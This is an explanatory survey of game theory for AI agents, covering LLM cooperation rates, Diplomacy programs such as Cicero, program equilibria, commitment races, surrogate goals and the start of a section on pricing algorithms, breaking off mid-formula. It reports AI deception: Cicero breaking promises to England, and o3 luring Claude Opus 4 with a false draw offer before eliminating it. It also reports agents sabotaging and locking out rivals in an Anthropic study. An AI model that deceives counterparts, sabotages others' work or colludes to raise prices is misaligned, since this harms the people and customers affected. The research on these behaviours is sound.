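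But Affonso found that the most cooperative of the 25 models in that study cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single games. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or generation did. Even so, a company's older models can be a poor guide to its newer ones. Both of the older OpenAI models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments cooperated on at least 80% of their moves, although the two studies used different prompts and opponents, which may explain part of the difference.

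Affonso also tested whether more cooperative models are softer bargainers and found that they aren't. In bargaining games against each other, models demanded shares of between 32% and 51%, and how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma didn't predict how much they demanded. Someone choosing a negotiating agent therefore can't infer from its record of cooperation how large a share it will ask for or how small a share it will accept.

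## Poker programs and the negotiation game Diplomacy

The strongest poker programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, without studying human games. This is enough in two-player poker because an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. When researchers tried the same approach in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, the program did well among copies of itself but poorly among unfamiliar players.

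### Learning from regret

A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by taking that action. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, use an algorithm called regret matching, which two copies of a program can run against each other:

1. Each copy keeps a running total of its regret for every action, starting from zero.
2. In each round, it picks among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it picks any action at random.
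3. Once it sees the opponent's action, it works out what each of its own actions would have earned, subtracts the average earnings of the mix it was using, and adds the result to that action's total.
4. After many rounds, its final strategy is the average of all the mixes it used.

In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, player A starts at random and player B shows paper. Scissors would have won a dollar, paper would have tied and rock would have lost, so A's totals are +1 for scissors, 0 for paper and −1 for rock. A therefore plays scissors next, and B shows rock. Rock would have done $1 better than scissors, and paper $2 better. The totals are now 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, so A next plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Both players' mixes keep changing because each exploits the other's habits, but their averages approach one third for each move, which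 is the equilibrium. The averages also approach an equilibrium in any other finite two-player zero-sum game.

Poker has far more situations than rock-paper-scissors, so poker programs track regrets separately at each decision, group similar situations, and refine their strategy during play. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two well-known programs, Libratus and Pluribus. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. In 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

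The two-player guarantee covers Libratus's game but not Pluribus's. With six players, regret matching may not reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy can lose if the other players' strategies come from different equilibria. The theory therefore does not predict Pluribus's success, which is experimental evidence about six-player poker. Poker is a favourable case for these methods because its players have little to gain from helping one another and the rules forbid collusion.

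In a bargaining game, the same four steps can lead to different equilibria. In Stastny and colleagues' simplest game, matching on the first option gives the players 4 and 1, and matching on the second gives them 2 each. If both happen to pick the first option in the first round, both then have positive regret only for that option, and they pick it forever. The same happens with the second option if both start there. If their first picks differ, later draws decide which option they settle on. Players from pairs that settled on different options then fail to coordinate when they play each other, much as LOLA agents from different training runs did.

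### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of Diplomacy's seven players commands a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Each turn, the players write down orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time.

In Diplomacy, a unit can support another unit's move, including another player's. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy while Germany orders one there from Munich, and neither gets in. If a second French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. The designers made the game so that nobody can win without such support from other players.

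Before each turn in Diplomacy, the players negotiate in private, and nothing binds them to what they say. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In Diplomacy, the seven players' scores always add up to the same total, so the game is zero-sum. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so they face a bargaining problem. Suppose England and France could take Belgium if one moved in and the other supported it. If both move in, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody enters. Either country moving in with the other's support can be an equilibrium, but each would rather be the one that gets Belgium.

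### A program that only knew itself

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player can have more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders on a single turn, so one neural network proposes plausible combinations and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA runs regret matching on the proposals, plays the result, and uses it to train both networks.

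In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 78% overall after a correction for luck. A program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games, so DORA's strategy was still some way from an equilibrium.

The seven-player results were very different. In the table, one copy of a program plays six copies of another, and equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

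| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The single player did worse than average in every case but one, and in that case both programs had started from human games. The two DORA runs differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This suggests that each run had settled on its own conventions, like the pairs that settled on different options in the smaller game. More training wouldn't necessarily help, because a program that practises only with itself can't learn which conventions strangers use, and if it learned to negotiate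 this way, it would be unlikely even to use English.

### Staying close to human play

A program could instead learn conventions by imitating people, but imitators also copy mistakes and tend to play worse than the experts they learn from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with the search for an equilibrium in a method called piKL. Each player in the calculation maximises

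expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the agent's mix of actions and τ is the mix that a model of human play predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent more often takes actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for this divergence.

If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best mix gives each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(payoff/λ). Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer order is slightly better, with a payoff of 0.6 compared with 0.5. The agent then chooses the rarer order this often:

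| λ | Agent chooses the rarer, better order |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.01 | more than 99.9% |

The agent imitates people when λ is large and pursues payoff when λ is small, though even then very strange actions carry a significant penalty. An order that people choose once in a million times needs a payoff advantage of about 14λ to be as likely as one they nearly always choose. The calculation applies the same penalty to all seven players, so the agent expects the others to pursue their interests in recognisably human ways.

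Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy against six copies of a program that imitates people. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better. So even a designer who cares only about the score has a reason to include a small penalty. But the opponents were programs, and people might have adapted to piKL's play in ways that imitators can't.

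### Diplodocus among people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with human opponents. They replaced plain regret matching in DORA's training with a version of piKL and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. It assumes that other players have different values of λ, because some people follow habit more closely than others. Diplodocus itself plays with a very low λ after the first turn, so it is closer to a best response to human-like players than to an equilibrium among copies of itself.

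The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to a model that imitated human play. The ranks cover only the 43 participants, including programs, that played at least five games.

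| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with higher λ | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, trained with lower λ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, too large to tell whether Diplodocus played better or worse than the best people or BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players then reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

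### What Cicero's promises were worth

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played the full game with conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games and joined to a planner that penalises departures from human behaviour. On each turn, Cicero works like this:

1. The planner predicts everyone's orders from the board and the conversations, and picks Cicero's own orders.
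2. For each message, the planner also picks orders that the recipient might plausibly give and that would help Cicero. The language model writes a message to fit both sets of orders.
3. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be bad strategy.
4. The planner revises the plan whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When time runs out, Cicero plays the latest version.

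Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing messages on the orders Cicero intends to give "maximizes Cicero's honesty". The design ties Cicero's messages about the current turn to its plans at that moment. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had neither the plan nor the state of the board.

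But Cicero isn't bound by its sincere statements of intent. It can offer England support, receive a better proposal from Germany, and change its orders without telling England. Its statements about later turns are even less reliable, because the planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model uses a prediction of what people would do, so a promise about next year reflects what a person might plan in that position, which may not be what Cicero will do.

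In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. England would have had good reason to feel deceived, regardless of what Cicero's planner was calculating when it sent each message.

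Cicero appears more honest than its opponents in a broader comparison. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They counted a commitment as broken whenever a player agreed to an order and then didn't give it, even if the player had changed its mind. They also asked people to mark their own lies. Cicero won nearly every game and was less deceptive than the people, but it was also less persuasive, and people could reliably tell that it was a program. These findings are compatible with Park and colleagues' example, since people who play Diplomacy expect to betray each other, and Cicero can break promises but still break fewer than people do.

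Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked how much of Cicero's success came from talking. In each of 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three could send messages. The most helpful kind of message added about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Copies of Cicero share the same conventions, so they may have little left to settle by talking. A silent player among people might lose far more, because allies would have no reason to trust it.

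### Language models at the same table

Cicero needed a planner made for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiations, without special training. The larger models did best, but smaller ones still played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trained a language model specifically for the no-press version. When it played one power against six copies of an opponent, its average score was 23.0%, above the 14.3% that equal players would get. Its opponents included a version of Cicero without its usual equilibrium search.

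Some of these models' wins came from exploitation. In one game that Duffy described in the newsletter *Every* in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw. The contest's rules didn't allow draws, and o3 then betrayed and eliminated Claude. One game is little evidence of how either model usually behaves, but it shows how a model can lose by believing an offer it could have checked against the rules.

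### When agents disagree about what is fair

A Diplomacy program can stay close to human play because records exist of many thousands of human games. Two companies that train negotiating agents separately may have no such shared reference. In the more complex of Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can take one kind of coin only by stepping onto it together, and it is worth more to one of them. The other kind belongs to a single player, who can take it alone.

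Some agents followed the utilitarian rule and always went for the joint coin, which gives the largest total. Others followed an inequality-averse rule, under which the player who gains less from joint coins should sometimes take a coin alone. In the table, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two rules, and 0 is complete failure.

| First player's rule | Second player's rule | Score |
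|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Averse to inequality | Averse to inequality | 0.95 |
| Utilitarian | Averse to inequality | 0.12 |
| Averse to inequality | Utilitarian | 0.92 |
| Utilitarian | Accepts either | 0.69 |

Both kinds of agent cooperated with their own kind, but mixed pairs cooperated in only one of the two arrangements, probably because of which player held which rule. If the player who gains less follows the equality rule, it takes coins alone, and its utilitarian partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. If the rules are swapped, the player who gains less never claims the extra coins that its partner would have allowed. As in the $100 example, the two sides clash only when each holds the principle that favours it. That is the more likely case in practice, since a company has a reason to prefer the fairness rule that pays it more.

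A designer therefore has to choose an equilibrium as well as a way of computing one. Otherwise, the equilibrium may depend on the random start of a training run, as seems to have happened with DORA. Anchoring an agent to human play works well when its partners are people or agents that learned from people, but it would not have helped much at a table with six copies of DORA. Anchoring also preserves existing conventions, fair or not. If sellers in some market have always conceded first, a selling agent with a large λ will too.

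## Agents that can read each other's code and commit

In Diplomacy, Cicero could promise England its support and then change its orders, because its messages did not commit it to any move. A software agent could back up a promise by showing the other side the program that will choose its move. Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They can also make threats that are hard to ignore, but if two agents do so at the same time, both may have to carry out their threats.

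### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Suppose A and B play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program equilibrium* (2004).

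The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Grim trigger can only punish a defector in later rounds, but this program does so in the same round, so it works however little the players care about the future.

Any difference between the programs leads to defection. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would be enough, as would writing the same rule with its two halves swapped. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which the programs could hardly be identical. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 and an AI system to manage it. A fund gets 3 units of value from each dollar it spends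 on cleaning up its own town, and 2 units from each dollar that either fund spends on fighting climate change. If both clean up their towns, they get 30,000 units each. If both fight climate change, they get 40,000 each, but either could get 50,000 by cleaning up its town while the other fights climate change. Each fund's program may well contain code about its own town, so the two wouldn't match even if both funds wanted to cooperate.

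### Cooperation by proof

A program could instead base its choice on what its opponent will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that use formal logic to reason about each other. The basic one, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It therefore never cooperates with a defector, as long as the axioms it reasons from are consistent.

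It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with their code, and so, it seems, would mutual defection. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P. Any such system can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for FairBot:

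1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to its own provability: "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can prove both S and that S has a proof, and together these prove P. We have assumed that if P has a proof, it is true, so P is true. We have now proved that if S has a proof, then P is true, which is S. So S does have a proof, and P follows.

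A program that searches every possible proof might never finish. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) therefore considers a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such FairBots still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. A bigger obstacle is that many AI agents are large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible.

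### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would respond to it and copies that move. If ε were zero, two of these programs would simulate each other forever.

If ε is positive, the two programs always cooperate. A's program may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on, but each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating immediately. The probability that the chain continues past n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to A's program. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

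A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 1 when Oesterheld's program simulates it. With ε = 0.05, the defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. A larger ε would make the chains of simulations shorter but increase the defector's average payoff. With these payoffs, an opponent could profit by defecting some of the time once ε exceeded one third.

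Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. The table also includes PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues' variant of FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same program written differently | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
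|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's, with ε = 0.05 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

A designer who wants to exploit unconditional cooperators would choose PrudentBot, which gets 5 against them instead of 3. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that all the programs here except the copy-only one also cooperate with each other, provided that PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with defectors with probability ε. Designers who have never spoken could therefore choose different methods and their agents would still cooperate.

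Simulation gets harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program would simulate two others, and with ε = 0.05 each of those simulations would start 1.9 more on average, so the total could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go.

### What else programs can enforce

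Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs. A pair of average payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by some choice of strategies and each gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. (The theorem needs programs that are certain to finish, and Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops.)

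In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes the unequal arrangement in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If each program finds the code it expects in the other, B's cooperates and A's defects with probability 1/2. A program that finds different code defects. This arrangement required a δ above 0.85 in the repeated game, but here a single round is enough. In the $100 demand game, either player could hold the other down to zero, so every split is possible. Reading each other's code helps agents enforce a split but doesn't determine which one they choose.

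### Disclosing a secret only in return for another

An agent that publishes its code can reveal information its owner wants to keep private. For example, the motorcycle is worth $600 to a buyer and $500 to its owner. If the owner's agent published its code, the buyer could look for the minimum price in it, or run the program with lower and lower offers until it refused, and then offer $500. But if both sides keep their values secret, and the buyer bids low while the owner asks high, they may not trade at all.

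Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a solution to this in 2022. The owner's program reveals the owner's value only if the buyer's program will reveal the buyer's value on the same terms. If both do, they trade at the midpoint, $550, and gain $50 each. If either won't, neither learns anything and both fall back on sealed offers. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such programs can reach efficient deals despite private information.

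Buyers with high values would still rather haggle, but the owner's program could refuse to trade with any buyer that doesn't disclose. A buyer that kept its secret would then get nothing, so high-value buyers would disclose too. The threat works because the owner's program will carry it out even when a sale would be profitable.

### Why it pays to commit first

An owner could use the same power to demand a higher price. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and if one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

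*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a game with the same structure. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. If both send an army to demand it, they fight a devastating war. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

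If Aliceland commits to demanding the desert and Bobbesia sees this in time, Bobbesia's best response is to yield, so Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets nothing. A readable program that always demands is such a commitment.

### Commitment races

Bobbesia can reason the same way. If both countries commit to their demands before either can check what the other has done, they go to war. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 and named it the commitment race, because each side wants to commit as early as possible.

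Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a probability p that Bobbesia has already committed. If Aliceland commits now, its expected payoff is 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p. If it waits, it yields and gets 0 when Bobbesia has committed, and gets 1 when Bobbesia hasn't, assuming both countries then yield. Waiting is therefore worth 1 − p, so committing now is better whenever p is below one quarter. This is the same threshold as for demanding the desert in the original game. The option to commit has therefore moved the game of chicken to an earlier date without resolving it. If each side commits immediately a quarter of the time, they go to war in one of every sixteen encounters on average.

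AI agents may race to commit first, partly because software can adopt a binding rule instantly, possibly faster than anyone else can verify it. An agent that looks first and finds its opponent already committed will also want to yield, so it might do better to commit without looking, even though it would then be making its most important decision while it knows least about the other side.

One reply is to make commitments conditional. A program could demand the desert unless the other side had committed first. Two such programs would avoid war if they could agree on who was first, but each would still have a reason to rush to commit. Another reply is to refuse to reward commitments made to gain an advantage. If more than a quarter of opponents refuse to yield to anyone who commits to an unfair demand, rushing to commit is no longer worthwhile. Agents with different ideas of fairness may then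 end up in conflict, but rejecting unfair offers only some of the time would reduce the damage.

The most practical reply is that a commitment has no effect on an opponent that can't verify it. A company can usually override its own software, and its opponents know this. That makes races less likely at present, but it also rules out the cooperative programs described above, which need the same verification. The case for expecting races is so far theoretical, with no record of deployed agents colliding in this way.

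### Making war harmless

The two countries could avoid war by tossing a coin for the desert. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2 and will reject a coin toss worth only 1 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for agreements that both sides would accept without having to agree on how the game will go. They call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have turned out.

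In the full version of their game, a country can also choose not to raise an army.

| | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, yield | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: army, yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: no army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: no army, yield | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

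Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one and play the smaller game above. In the lower right corner, where neither has an army, the payoffs are the same except that two conflicting demands lead to a harmless stand-off worth 1 to each country.

Each country leaves the decision to an expert commission, and the improvement lies in the instructions:

1. Each country tells its commission not to raise an army.
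2. It also tells the commission to treat a stand-off as if it were as bad as a war, with a payoff of −3.
3. The instructions apply only if the other country gives its commission the same ones. Otherwise, a country could gain by secretly keeping its army.

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Where those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. In the equilibrium where each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the change can't leave either of them worse off.

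The pretended loss makes the agreement safe. If the commissions used the real payoffs, both would always demand the desert, and the countries would get 1 each. That is worse for a country whose opponent would have backed down. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have to assume that the commissions ignore options that are always worse and play two games with the same structure in the same way. Human negotiators might make bolder demands if they know that nobody will get hurt, but designers could perhaps build software that doesn't change its demands for this reason.

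A safe Pareto improvement removes the waste from conflict, but it also leaves every efficient outcome as it was, however unequal. If Bobbesia would have backed down by default, it still gets nothing under the agreement.

### Surrogate goals

One side can apply the same idea to a threat. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, which is a goal added only to attract threats. The agent would care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

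Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales and the agent refuses 30% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, Bob loses an average of $300 per threat because some threats are carried out. With it, carried-out threats cost him nothing, but Alice can still exploit him the other 70% of the time, when her threat succeeds and drives him out of the market.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. The aim was for the model to give in to both equally often. They compared four methods:

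- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to answer the money-burning threat as it had answered the ordinary one
- a three-step procedure that detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond to the translation in a fresh conversation
- the same procedure with a model specially trained to translate

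Fine-tuning did best at making the model respond the same way to both threats. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the plain prompt did much worse. In the three-step procedure, the model that decides is not told that the threat was harmless, so it has no extra reason to refuse.

An agent with this goal should not start protecting money from fire in general. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 other scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. Neither method made the models generally more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

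The models tested were older, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their only options were to give in or refuse. The experiment tested only the target of the threat, so we can't conclude from it whether an agent in Alice's position would agree to threaten the surrogate goal instead.

### Credibility, and which improvement to choose

Alice has no reason to switch threats unless she believes that Bob's agent cares about burnt money as much as it appears to. Once she has switched, Bob would gain if his agent stopped caring. Even if she trusts the agent, she is indifferent between the two threats. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent give in slightly less often to threats of real harm, but if Alice didn't notice the change, she would carry out more of those threats.

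*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) reduces the need for trust by using promises whose breach becomes visible during play. For example, the other side can see if an agent breaks a promise not to raise an army. But if an agent promises to dislike burnt money as much as bad publicity, a single refusal doesn't show whether it broke that promise. The refusal could mean that the agent was bluffing about its goal or that it would have refused any threat.

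The other problem is that there may be several safe improvements. Suppose the two countries could also agree that Aliceland will annex the desert peacefully whenever both demand it. Aliceland prefers that arrangement and Bobbesia prefers the stand-off, so they have to bargain over which to adopt. If they can't agree, they are back in a game that could end in war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instructing agents to accept whichever safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. Either arrangement is better than war for both countries, so a country that accepts the other's proposal still benefits, but it gives up the choice of arrangement, as flexible agents did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

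In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs renegotiate instead. Each keeps its original demand, but if the demands would lead to a wasteful outcome, both move to a better one. Under mild assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where the player gets its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the two-by-two game between the countries, that payoff is 0, so neither would have to suffer the −3 of war. The players can secure this payoff without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

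Payments make more agreements possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds an option to chicken that lets player 2 concede completely, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this option without being paid, but player 1 gains enough from it to pay player 2. The players agree to write down their usual choices first, and then to take real actions and make payments that depend on what they wrote.

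| Choices on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 dares, for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, which turns 8 and 0 into 5 and 3. Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players' incentives stay the same. Here the players know their real payoffs and can't pretend that a harmless outcome is terrible. The outcome when both dare must therefore still be bad for them, so the agreement has them really crash 5 times out of 12 when that happens. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more frequent and larger.

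### Experiments with programs and agents

Filan took part in a tournament for short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code, where many entrants just looked for a piece of text that signalled cooperation. In an earlier tournament of this kind, as Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained such text and defected anyway. Programs that look for such text are therefore much easier to exploit than programs that prove or simulate their opponent's behaviour.

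Language models can now write such programs. In 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play repeated games in which each model could read the other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Access to code therefore didn't always lead the models to cooperate, which is consistent with the folk theorem, since it allows many possible equilibria.

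Agents can also settle a conflict without binding commitments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model each had to convert one piece of software into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested. All the models escalated to sabotaging their rivals' work, but 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even the more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

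### What agents would have to verify

A cooperative program is only useful if the other side knows it is the one that will run. Publishing source code doesn't prove this, because a company could run a different program or switch programs after the other side has committed. For an agent built on a language model, the program includes the model's parameters, its prompt, its tools and any person who can overrule it. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating prompts as the programs and the model as the machine that runs them. This setup would be easier to inspect if both sides used the same model, but each would still need proof of which model and prompt the other was using.

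Oesterheld's program also needs to simulate its opponent, which must not be able to tell the simulation from the real negotiation. Otherwise it would cooperate in the simulation and then defect. Companies are unlikely to give a rival a working copy of their negotiating agent, especially if the rival could use it to find their lowest price. A third party both sides trust, or hardware both can check, could run the two agents together and reveal only the agreed result. Conditional disclosure also needs proof that the disclosed limits are true.

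Agents that can't meet all these requirements may still be able to commit gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. Two software agents could do this by adding lines of code that rule out particular moves. The steps must be ordered so that neither side would ever gain by stopping, and some games have no such order.

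## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Two shops that compete for the same customers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion when sellers keep prices high by punishing any seller who lowers theirs, and tacit collusion when they do so without communicating. Some researchers use "algorithmic collusion" more loosely, for any high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

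### Two sellers and a hundred customers

Suppose A and B sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. Each day both set a price without seeing the other's, and each of 100 customers buys one unit from A, one from B, or nothing. Some customers prefer one product to the other, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of them. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, A sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

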